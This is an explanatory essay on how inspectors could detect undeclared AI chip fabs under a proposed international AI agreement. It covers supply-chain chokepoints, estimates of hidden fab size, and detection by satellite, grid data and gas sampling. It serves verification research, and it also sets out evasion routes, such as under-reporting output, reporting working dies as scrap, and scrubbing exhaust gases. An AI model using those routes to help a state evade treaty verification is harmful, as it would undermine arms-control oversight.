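# Detecting undeclared AI chip fabrication

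## What an AI chip takes to make, and what undeclared production means

Undeclared AI chip fabrication is when a party to an international agreement makes AI chips without reporting them to the other parties. No such agreement exists yet, but several groups have drafted one, because training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised processors, which inspectors can count, unlike ideas or copies of software. A count that misses a chip factory (a "fab") is of little use, because the fab can keep producing chips for many years. Anyone who wants to limit AI by limiting chips therefore needs to know whether a state could make them in secret.

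One of the most detailed draft agreements is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI. It proposes that states move every cluster of AI chips above 16 "H100-equivalents" into monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100-equivalents because the TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

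Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. A single silicon wafer fits roughly sixty chips of that size, so even a very bad secret fab could technically break the limit with one wafer. But Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold above which their draft bans training runs outright. A state that cheats for strategic gain would want at least thousands of chips.

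### From design to server

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is a good guide to the sequence. Engineers first write down what the chip should do, then build an abstract model of its logic and use design software to turn that model into a physical layout. They design for one manufacturing process, using a kit of rules that the fab supplies. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer.

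Mask makers then use light or an electron beam to draw the layout onto photomasks, plates that work like stencils. They distort the pattern to cancel out the bending of light during printing. A modern processor needs dozens of masks.

In the fab, machines lay a thin film on a wafer, usually a silicon disc 300 mm across, and coat the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the mask, a developer washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine removes the film where the coating is gone. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and clean it. The cycle repeats with new masks until the transistors are complete, and then again for the layers of metal wiring that connect them.

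The whole process takes several hundred steps, and small error rates compound. If each of 500 steps independently left 99.9% of the dies (the individual chips on the wafer) intact, about 61% would survive to the end. At 99.5% a step, about 8% would, so a newcomer can own every machine and still produce mostly scrap.

Technicians next cut the wafer into dies, test them, and package the good ones. An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that come from separate fabs. Advanced packaging joins these stacks to the processor. In CoWoS, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's version, they sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot make these connections dense enough, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. After final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, assemblers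 mount the accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers.

A few firms lead at almost every step.

| Step | Leading firms |
|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
| Masks | The largest fabs make their own; Photronics and Dai Nippon Printing sell them |
| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO |
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon and Canon for older types |
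| Deposition and etching machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC |
| Test machines | Advantest, Teradyne |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron |

Some parts of the industry are more concentrated than others. Nvidia has more than 60% of AI computing capacity and Google and Amazon have most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, based on figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That market includes older and simpler chips. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90%, although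 TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released "2 nm" products before TSMC did, early this year. In the second quarter, SK Hynix held 50% of the HBM market and Samsung 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by SamMobile (2026).

### What lithography does, and what "7 nm" means

Lithography sets the limit on how finely a fab can draw. The usual measure is the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern, and the smallest half-pitch that a single exposure can print is

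half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ reflects the skill of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light, with water between lens and wafer, and have an NA of 1.35. At a k₁ of 0.27 they print a half-pitch just under 40 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, use 13.5 nm light. With the standard NA of 0.33 they reach about 13 nm at a more relaxed k₁ of 0.32.

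Chipmakers name their processes, or "nodes", in nanometres too. The name was once roughly a measurement, but since about the end of the 1990s it has been a label for a generation of technology. In TSMC's first "7 nm" process, the finest wires repeated every 40 nm and the transistor gates every 54 nm or more. In 2021 Intel gave the name "Intel 7" to a process it had been calling 10 nm. The "4N" process behind Nvidia's H100 belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family.

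The wires of that first 7 nm process had a half-pitch of 20 nm, well below what one immersion exposure can print. TSMC made them without EUV by splitting a layer's pattern over repeated exposures and etches (multipatterning), so a building without EUV machines may still make advanced chips. "7 nm" is also a marketing term, so the drafters of an agreement would do better to restrict wire pitch or transistor density, which inspectors can measure on a finished chip, than "7 nm and below".

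### Correct declarations and complete ones

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) describes a system in which states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check the accounts by measuring on site, verifying the layout of facilities and keeping them under surveillance. These checks test whether a declaration is correct. Safeguards specialists use the term "completeness" for the separate question of whether the state also has a secret facility. A state can pass all of these checks and still have one. For example, before 1991 Iraq ran parts of a clandestine weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a site that international inspectors were visiting regularly.

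For chips, correctness means that a declared fab started the number of wafers it reported, got the yield it reported, and sent the chips where it said. Inspectors have something to count when they check this. Completeness means that no undeclared chips exist, which no single visit can establish. The only available evidence is a search that finds none, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

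Suppose, as a made-up example, that the other parties see a 10% chance that some state runs a hidden fab. If their search would find an existing one nine times in ten, and it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the search would succeed only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%, and the parties have learned rather little. They therefore need to estimate how likely they would be to detect a hidden fab through its size, purchases, machines or people.

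### Why watch the factories

Instead of looking for undeclared fabrication, an inspectorate could look for the data centers where illicit chips would have to run. This works for the largest sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100, though their own limit is 16.

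Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give three reasons to track chips rather than look for data centers. First, developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a violator could use twenty clusters of 5,000 chips each. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and could be hidden among the some 500 data centers worldwide that already exceed 10 MW. Second, most data centers have nothing to do with AI (over 80% of the industry's power went to other work in 2024), so inspecting them all would mean intruding on many sensitive sites for no gain. Third, the AI chip supply chain has fewer than 20 relevant fabs.

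Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reason in *How to Catch a GPU* that if production is tracked and every new chip enters the monitored system, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. That first search would be hard. They report that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers covers 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and that Epoch could not attribute about 4.5 million of the 20.2 million to a specific company. But a hidden stockpile is finite and wears out within years unless a hidden fab replenishes it. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some tracking of chip production, and three include inspections of fabs.

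Article VI of the MIRI draft is the most developed version. A technical body would follow every new AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared facility, and production would stop at any plant where tracking was not feasible. The body would also supervise the closing or conversion of monitored plants. Chips could move fairly freely between parties, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Equipment transfers to non-parties would face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a state might join, build up an industry and then withdraw. For the same reason, the council could cap annual output.

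The case for expecting detection to work is that AI chip production depends on a few chokepoints. A current AI accelerator needs an advanced processor die, which almost always comes from TSMC and, according to MIRI, is mostly made with a process that only two or three plants support. Making that die takes EUV machines from one company. The accelerator also needs HBM, which two or three companies supply, and advanced packaging, which TSMC essentially controls. A violator would have to reproduce every link in secret, so inspectors in principle need airtight control of only one link and can monitor the others as a backup. If the tracking system failed completely, the parties could still halt production altogether, because there are so few plants.

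I find no serious dispute in this literature that the argument describes Nvidia's supply chain well.

However, market share measures who sells chips at a profit, and a government that cheats does not need a profit, so it can accept poor yields, slower chips and older methods. China already makes AI chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. That is about 1% to 2% of American output and thousands of times the MIRI limit. If China joined an agreement, it would presumably declare those plants and accept monitoring of them, but the same engineers and domestic suppliers could equip an undeclared one.

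Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because a fab capable of making them would be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this barrier to weaken as AI developers learn to do more with less computing power, because smaller, cruder fabs would then be enough. But they think a covert fab would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

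### Three routes to undeclared chips

A state could build a new plant in secret. It would have to hide the construction, the power supply, the deliveries and several hundred kinds of work inside, and get its machines without taking them from declared fabs. Even perfect records at the declared fabs would reveal nothing about the plant. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that customs data would not necessarily help either, because chips that a state makes at home never cross a border.

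Upgrading a legacy plant avoids much of that exposure. Thousands of everyday products use chips from processes of 28 nm or above, and a plant that makes them already has clean rooms, ultrapure water, specialised gases and trained staff. The plant is already known to be a fab, so only its new capability has to be hidden. The immersion DUV machines that print 28 nm chips can also print much finer ones through multipatterning. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) proposes that export controls classify lithography machines by what they can produce, regardless of what the buyer declares, and the same rule would suit an arms-control agreement. The MIRI draft covers plants "potentially producing" AI chips but leaves the definition to an annex. If that annex listed only today's advanced fabs, it would miss an upgraded legacy plant.

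The remaining route is for a declared advanced fab to under-report its output. Its machines, staff and electricity use are all legitimate, and only its production figures are false. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its target for 3 nm production to 165,000 wafers a month. One per cent of that is 1,650 wafers, which have room for about 100,000 dies the size of an H100's. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, but that estimate is far too coarse to reveal a missing 1%.

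Illicit processor dies would also be hard to spot among legitimate ones. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took only about 12% of the world's advanced processor dies in 2025, so most of what these fabs make is for phones, computers and other products. The same four companies took over 90% of CoWoS packaging and HBM, where a diverted batch would be much more noticeable. A fab manager might not even need to hide the wafers. He could report working dies as scrap, which would be hard to check because chipmakers keep their true yields secret.

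## How large a hidden fab would have to be

A new plant, an upgraded one and one with a dishonest operator all need about the same number of wafers to produce a given amount of computing power. An analyst can therefore estimate the size of a hidden fab from the amount of computing power that would worry the other parties. With roughly 2026 Chinese technology, producing 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) would take about 2,200 wafer starts per month (wpm) for two years. That is small by commercial standards, a little over 1% of TSMC's target for its 3 nm process.

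### From wafers to computing power

A common estimate of how many dies fit on a round wafer is

N = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies that the wafer's edge cuts off, by dividing the circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

The processor die in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI accelerator of 2025, measures about 665 mm². On a 300 mm wafer the first term comes to 106 and the second to 26, which leaves 80 dies. A 910C contains two of these dies and performs roughly 80% as many operations per second as an H100, so one die counts as about 0.4 H100e. This figure is a working assumption, and it is too high if the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory.

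SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes these dies on its 7 nm process. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the process had a yield of about 30%, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*. At that yield, 24 of the 80 dies on each wafer work, which is equivalent to about 10 H100e. A stock of 500,000 H100e would then take about 52,000 wafers, or 2,200 a month for two years. Building a new plant would add to that time.

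Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, which they put at 45,000 wpm by the end of 2025. At 30% yield, a million dies a year would take about 3,500 wpm, or 8% of that capacity, which agrees with their claim if the million is an annual figure. They also write that 20,000 wpm would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". This cannot be right, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies even with no defects. They probably mean millions per year.

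The total of 52,000 wafers is not unusual either. By autumn 2024, SMIC had processed tens of thousands of wafers of Ascend processor dies for Huawei, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

All of this concerns only processor dies. If each hidden chip used eight HBM stacks, as the 910C does, the cheater would also need about five million stacks.

### Which assumption matters most

The whole calculation fits on one line:

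wafers per month = H100e wanted / (months × dies per wafer × yield × H100e per die)

The table shows the wafer starts per month that would produce 500,000 H100e in two years, with 80 dies on each wafer.

| Yield | 0.2 H100e per die | 0.4 H100e per die | 0.8 H100e per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,900 | 6,500 | 3,200 |
| 30% | 4,300 | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| 60% | 2,200 | 1,100 | 540 |
| 90% | 1,400 | 720 | 360 |

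Yield and chip performance have the same proportional effect on the required size of the fab, but yield probably matters more to the estimate because outsiders know it less well. If the hidden fab copies a declared design, inspectors can test a declared chip and learn its performance fairly precisely. They cannot measure the yield of a plant they have not found, and even its managers will not know the yield until they have run the process for a while.

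The uncertainty about yield is also lopsided. Raising yield from 30% to 100% would cut the number of wafers needed by a factor of only 3.3. But a secret team might do much worse than SMIC, which reached its yield through years of practice and large commercial orders. At a yield of 5%, the team would need six times as many wafers. On balance this helps inspectors, because a lower yield requires a bigger fab.

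A yield figure means little without a die size, however. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and a die works only if none lands on it. The yield is then e^(−D×S), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and S is the die's area. A yield of 30% on a 665 mm² die implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre, and the same process would yield 83% on a 100 mm² phone chip. If the 30% referred to phone chips, almost no Ascend dies would work, and SMIC clearly makes some. The lower yield on large dies is one reason SMIC has given relatively little of its capacity to Ascend. Patel and colleagues note that smaller mobile processors make better business sense.

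A cheater could make do with a smaller fab by designing smaller dies. If Huawei's engineers split the 665 mm² die into two halves, a wafer would hold 176 half-size dies, and 55% of them would work. That would give 96 good halves, equivalent to 48 full dies, compared with 24 when the dies are made full-size. The fab could then shrink to about 1,100 wafers per month. However, the cheater would have to package twice as many dies and would lose some computing speed in the connections between them.

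Better manufacturing technology would shrink the fab further. If a hidden fab could make H100s at a 70% yield, it would get 44 good dies from the 63 on each wafer and need only about 470 wpm. The estimate of 2,200 wpm therefore applies to a state with SMIC's technology and would be several times too high for one that had somehow acquired TSMC's.

### Compared with the capacity China already has

How conspicuous a hidden fab of 2,200 wpm would be depends partly on how much advanced capacity surrounds it, and published estimates of that capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for processes of 7 nm and below at 45,000 wpm at the end of 2025, a figure they describe as conservative, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The hidden fab would amount to about 5% of the 2025 estimate and a little under 4% of the 2026 forecast.

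Nikkei's sources put China's 7 nm and 5 nm output much lower, at under 20,000 wpm in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. The hidden fab would then be at least 11% of the total. UBS, cited in the same article, puts all Chinese capacity at 28 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wpm, which also suggests a low figure because 7 nm lines can be only part of that capacity.

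Some of the gap may come from whether analysts count delivered machines or wafers. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought key equipment in advance but did not yet have the supporting equipment, so some of what it had bought might not form production lines this year. Counting machines would then give a higher number than counting wafers. This explanation is a guess, and I would not expect it to account for the whole gap.

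Analysts' estimates for SMIC, a listed company with known sites, differ by at least 25,000 wafers per month, more than ten times the hidden fab's output of 2,200. Analysts therefore could not detect the hidden fab by subtracting declared output from estimated capacity. Inspectors with access to SMIC's plants could measure declared output far more accurately, but they would still need an independent estimate of what capacity exists elsewhere.

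Huawei makes this harder. Patel and colleagues report that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from effectively nothing in 2022, and that a growing network of shell companies surrounds its fab projects. They cite reporting that suggests the fabs they believe to be Huawei's could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. I have seen no confirmation of this. In August, Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) still described SMIC as the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic. Two firms with links to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines, some for processes finer than 10 nm. Pilot lines are closer in scale to the hidden fab in the example than SMIC's main plants are.

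For now, the shortage of chipmaking capacity offers some protection against secret diversion, because firms waiting for capacity would notice if a government took 2,200 wpm of 7 nm production out of the market. SMIC ran at 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and could not fully meet demand. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint on China than chip design. In the third quarter, SMIC shifted its allocation towards Chinese customers because their demand was growing fastest, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. However, the waiting firms might not be able to tell why they were getting less, because the state will coordinate how the additional output is shared out, with Huawei receiving the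 most, according to VnEconomy.

The shortage may not last. According to Nikkei, China wants to reach 100,000 wpm at these nodes within one to two years and to add another 500,000 by 2030. The second target looks very hard to meet without foreign equipment, but if China did meet it, the hidden fab would be less than 0.4% of the country's advanced capacity.

### How many chips might escape monitoring

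The figure of 500,000 H100e is the upper end of a guess by a MIRI researcher, made in a defence of the institute's draft agreement. He expects monitoring to find the vast majority of existing chips but miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e, and he stresses that nobody knows. Making 10,000 H100e would take only about 1,000 wafers, or 43 a month for two years. The fifty-fold range in his guess is much wider than the plausible ranges for yield and performance.

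The other prominent estimate is that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. It comes from *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in which the two governments put nearly all AI chips under joint supervision and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The 98.5% figure is reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), but the blog's writer contributed some text to the scenario, so he is not an independent reviewer.

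In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world by then. The untraced 1.5% would be about 3 million. The group's median estimate of what China could divert is about 1.5 million, before accounting for the chance of detection.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach a decisive advantage. In the same scenario, unrestrained companies are only about a year from superintelligence when the agreement takes effect. The covert project would be much slower because computing power drives much of AI progress in the group's model, and the project has far less of it than the companies would have had.

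Both estimates mostly concern chips that already exist. The MIRI researcher's examples are chips hidden before the agreement starts and gaming processors collected and modified for the purpose. He expects monitoring to catch effectively all new production. The AI Futures estimate concerns chips that a state diverts before the agreement, and the plan relies on auditors in the few factories that can make AI chips. Neither figure measures how much an undeclared fab could add.

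A hidden fab could add a lot to a covert project's chip stock. The MIRI researcher knows of no good estimate of how long chips last, but if they lasted five years, a fab making about 860 wafers per month could keep a hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents from shrinking. The fab in the example, at 2,200 wafers per month, would make 2.5 million H100-equivalents in ten years, five times what the covert project in the scenario starts with. The claim that a covert project would need over a decade therefore holds only if there is no such fab.

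Tracing may also fall short of 98.5%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. The estimate assumes that only around a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered. AI Futures proposes to trace chips partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, but for a smuggled chip those records may end at a front company. Inspectors inside China would have other evidence, so tracing could still reach 98.5%, but I would treat that figure as a target more than a forecast.

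Diversion has so far been a bigger source of illicit computing power than the hidden fab in the example would be. Besides the smuggled chips, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. At 0.4 H100e each, these dies equal about 1.2 million H100e. A cheater would prefer diversion while it remains possible, so a hidden fab becomes attractive mainly once an agreement has stopped diversion.

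### Why the threshold moves

How much hidden computing power is dangerous depends partly on how much everyone else has. At the end of 2025 the world had about 22 million H100e, going by Epoch AI's percentages, and 500,000 would have been 2.3% of that. If the world total grew to 200 million, a cheater would need 4.5 million H100e to hold the same share, which would take about 19,600 wpm for two years. That is roughly all of China's advanced output, on Nikkei's figures. So if the danger is that a cheater overtakes the declared projects, a hidden fab would have to be larger to be useful as the world's computing power grows, which would make it easier to find.

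Better algorithms would reduce the size of the fab needed. If the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability halves every year, then after five years 16,000 H100-equivalents would do what 500,000 did at the start. A fab making 67 wafers per month could supply them in two years. Astral Codex Ten warns that once researchers can train a dangerous system on academic-grade hardware, agreements of this kind become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

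Chip controls alone would not stop algorithmic progress. The MIRI post cites early research finding that about two-thirds of recent algorithmic advances needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. MIRI therefore wants to restrict algorithmic research as well. AI Futures would instead make research public, which helps a covert project, but let declared computing power grow enough to keep that project far behind. If the research restrictions fail, a hidden fab of a given size is more dangerous under MIRI's approach, because the declared projects would not be pulling ahead.

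Below a certain output, however, making fewer chips does not make the building much smaller. Even a line that starts 67 wafers a month needs at least one machine for every kind of step, and people who can run them all.

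## What a fab shows from outside

The building around those machines must be almost free of vibration and dust, and it uses electricity, water and gases around the clock. Outsiders can observe some of this, and nobody could hide a large commercial fab from a satellite. A plant making about 2,200 wafers per month would be much harder to detect, because from outside it would look like many ordinary factories.

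### Building and running a fab

A lithography machine has to align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres, and footsteps or a passing lorry can ruin an exposure. Builders therefore give a fab a thick, stiff foundation. The machines stand on a heavy concrete floor full of holes, above a basement of pumps and pipes, and fans over the ceiling blow filtered air down through the holes. The cleanroom also needs widely spaced columns to leave room for long rows of machines. These features are easiest to recognise before the roof goes on, because afterwards a satellite image shows a large, windowless box.

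The American memory maker Micron plans four fabs at Clay, New York, each covering about 1.2 million square feet (11 hectares), half of it cleanroom. Up to 4,200 people a day would work on the site, and construction would last until 2041, according to ConstructConnect. Once a fab's shell is ready, lorries deliver the machines over many months.

A working fab needs an electrical substation, a plant that makes ultrapure water, tanks of nitrogen and other gases, exhaust scrubbers, and cooling towers. At TSMC's site in Arizona, vapour from the towers is visible on cold mornings, according to AZ Big Media's *Here's how TSMC Arizona is committing to environmental stewardship*. Staff arrive and leave in shifts, day and night, and an analyst could try to estimate their number from parked cars. This would be difficult at the Arizona site, where solar panels cover 4,000 of the parking spaces.

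### The same features at 2,200 wafers a month

Micron's campus is a useful reference point, although its figures are forecasts for full operation, not measurements. The company expects to need 48 million gallons of water a day and discharge up to 20 million gallons of wastewater, WRVO (2023) reported. The campus would use as much electricity as Vermont and New Hampshire combined, according to the New York Rural Water Association. The two states use roughly 16 TWh a year, an average of about 1.8 GW. The association also notes that the water and electricity forecasts had both doubled in less than a year.

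According to an appendix to NIST's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, Micron works out how much cleanroom it needs from the number of wafers it wants to make, so scaling by wafers is a reasonable start. If each fab in the project starts 50,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, which is common for large memory plants, the hidden plant would be 2% to 4% of the size of one of them. But a small plant cannot shrink in proportion, partly because it has to filter its air even when machines stand idle. The table therefore doubles the proportional figures, though the factor of two is a guess.

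| Feature | One Micron fab, as planned | Plant of 2,200 wpm |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom | 600,000 sq ft | 26,000–53,000 sq ft |
| Average electricity use | 460 MW | 20–40 MW |
| Water intake per day | 12 million gallons | 0.5–1.1 million gallons |
| Wastewater per day | up to 5 million gallons | up to 0.2–0.4 million gallons |

If the cleanroom again takes up half the floor space, the building would have 50,000 to 110,000 square feet, compared with about 180,000 for a typical Walmart Supercenter. The plant would use as much electricity as a mid-sized data center, of which hundreds exist. It would produce one-eleventh as much as each of TSMC's Arizona fabs, which start around 25,000 wafers a month according to an inference in AnandTech's *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act*. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that a capable fab would be too large to build in secret applies much better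 to plants like Micron's and TSMC's than to one of this size.

### What each sensor can resolve

Commercial optical satellites can resolve objects smaller than a metre, as Wasil and colleagues note. That is enough to recognise cooling towers, gas tanks, pipe racks and lorries, though the satellites cannot see inside the building. Other satellites photograph most of the world's land every day at about 3 metres per pixel, which is too coarse to identify equipment but fine enough to date the start of construction. Because companies keep old images, an analyst who learns of a suspicious address today can look up what stood there five years ago.

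Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and the best commercial ones resolve details half a metre across or smaller. They can follow a construction site through a cloudy season and detect metal crates in a yard, but their signals cannot penetrate a metal roof.

Thermal images are coarser. The American Landsat satellites, whose images are free, measure heat in pixels 100 metres wide. Cooling towers carry most of a plant's heat away as water vapour, which hardly warms any surface that the satellite measures. A plant may therefore not stand out even if it gives off 20 to 40 MW within one pixel, which is 2,000 to 4,000 watts per square metre and more than the midday sun delivers. An operator could also pump the heat into a large body of water, an evasion that Wasil and colleagues list for data centers. A warm roof would not be suspicious either, since it is normal for a factory.

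Electricity records could help more. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could steal grid data or install its own sensors on the grid. A fab's fans and pumps never stop, so its demand hardly varies between day and night, unlike that of a factory with one daytime shift. But data centers and aluminium smelters also run steadily, and a plant with its own generators might not appear in the grid's records at all.

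*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main layers of verification and treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. Three of the six layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The paper is about how states use AI chips, but its ranking also suits fabs, because much of what matters there happens indoors, out of satellites' view.

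### Fluorinated gases in the air

A fab also releases gases that drift across borders. Seven fluorinated gases make up 80% to 90% of a fab's direct greenhouse emissions, according to interface, a European think tank. Fabs use them to etch films and to clean the chambers of deposition machines. Two of the most important, nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) and carbon tetrafluoride (CF4), last for centuries or longer in the atmosphere and have almost no natural sources, so any rise in an air sample points to industry. American fabs have reported their emissions plant by plant to the EPA, but the operator of a secret fab would not, so inspectors would have to trace the gases back from air samples.

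Arnold, Manning and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia*, estimated emissions of the two gases using measurements from one station on the South Korean island of Jeju. An instrument there analysed the air every 130 minutes. For each hour, a weather model traced 5,000 imaginary particles backwards along the winds of the previous 30 days to show which areas the air had passed over. The researchers then calculated which map of emissions best explained a year of measurements.

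The finest cells in their model measured 0.352° by 0.234°, or about 32 by 26 km in South Korea. They never divided the emissions map into areas smaller than four cells, which cover about 3,300 km², twice the area of Greater London. At this resolution, the team found an NF3 hotspot on South Korea's south-east coast that coincided with a known factory at Ulsan. The factory makes NF3 for other companies, so it is not a fab, and the researchers could name it only because they already knew where it was. China's NF3 emissions were too uncertain to map. The method also attributed 74% of the world's CF4 emissions in 2012 to China, up from 45% or less in earlier years, a jump that Arnold and colleagues consider very likely spurious.

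Stations inside China help somewhat. *Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021* (Weng, An and colleagues, 2024) used nine of them and estimated that China's NF3 emissions rose from 950 to 1,410 tonnes a year. It located large emissions in the Pearl and Yangtze river deltas and in provinces such as Hubei and Shandong, each of which has many factories. *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024) also used nine stations, but most of them filled one flask of air a week. The study merged its grid into 150 regions and, for some years, still had fewer measurements than regions.

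Such estimates would not reveal one small fab. South Korea emitted about 600 tonnes of NF3 in 2015, when it had roughly a fifth of the world's wafer capacity, according to Arnold and colleagues. That capacity was probably about 1.5 million 300 mm wafers a month. If chip fabs had caused all the emissions, each wafer would account for about 33 grams, and a plant making 2,200 wafers a month would emit 0.9 tonnes a year. Weng and colleagues estimate that China emitted between 1,280 and 1,550 tonnes in 2021, a range of 270 tonnes. Even if a process with many extra etching steps released ten times as much gas per wafer, existing networks could not detect the plant, let alone locate it.

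Samplers close to the plant would do far better. Directly downwind of a steady source near the ground, the concentration of a gas is roughly

C = Q / (π × u × σ_y × σ_z)

where Q is the emission rate, u is the wind speed, and σ_y and σ_z describe how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards. Ten kilometres away, in average weather with a wind of 4 metres per second, σ_y is about 570 metres and σ_z about 150. An emission of 0.9 tonnes a year would then add around 10 parts per trillion of NF3 to a background of about 3, which a good laboratory could measure from a bottle of air. This is a textbook estimate, and nobody seems to have tried it on a hidden fab. Samplers within 10 km would probably need the inspected state's permission, and an operator who destroyed another 95% of the gas in the exhaust would cut the signal to half a part per trillion.

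A positive sample would also not show what kind of factory had released the gas. *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* points out that makers of solar cells and flat-panel displays use NF3 too. An and colleagues separate some industries by comparing hexafluoroethane (C2F6) with CF4. Aluminium smelters release less than 0.1 tonnes of C2F6 per tonne of CF4, while chip and display factories release more than 0.4. Eastern China's average was 0.28, which suggests a mixture. This ratio cannot be used to distinguish chip factories from display factories, because both have the same signature.

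### Recognising an AI chip fab

It is much harder to tell that a factory makes AI chips than to see the factory. Display factories are perhaps the easiest to exclude, because they process sheets of glass up to about 3 metres across and so tend to be larger than a hidden fab would need to be. Solar cell factories can tolerate more vibration than a fab, so images from the first months of construction might show a lighter foundation.

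The main difficulty is distinguishing an advanced fab from a legacy fab. Multipatterning at 7 nm uses more electricity and gas per wafer than 28 nm production, but an outsider who does not know the number of wafers cannot calculate use per wafer. A 7 nm plant that starts 2,200 wafers per month might look exactly like a 28 nm plant that starts 4,400.

Data centers are easier to assess from outside than fabs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that one Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW of power for AI. Power limits how many chips a data center can run, so analysts can estimate computing capacity fairly directly from it. Knowing a fab's power capacity helps little in identifying its process and not at all in estimating its yield.

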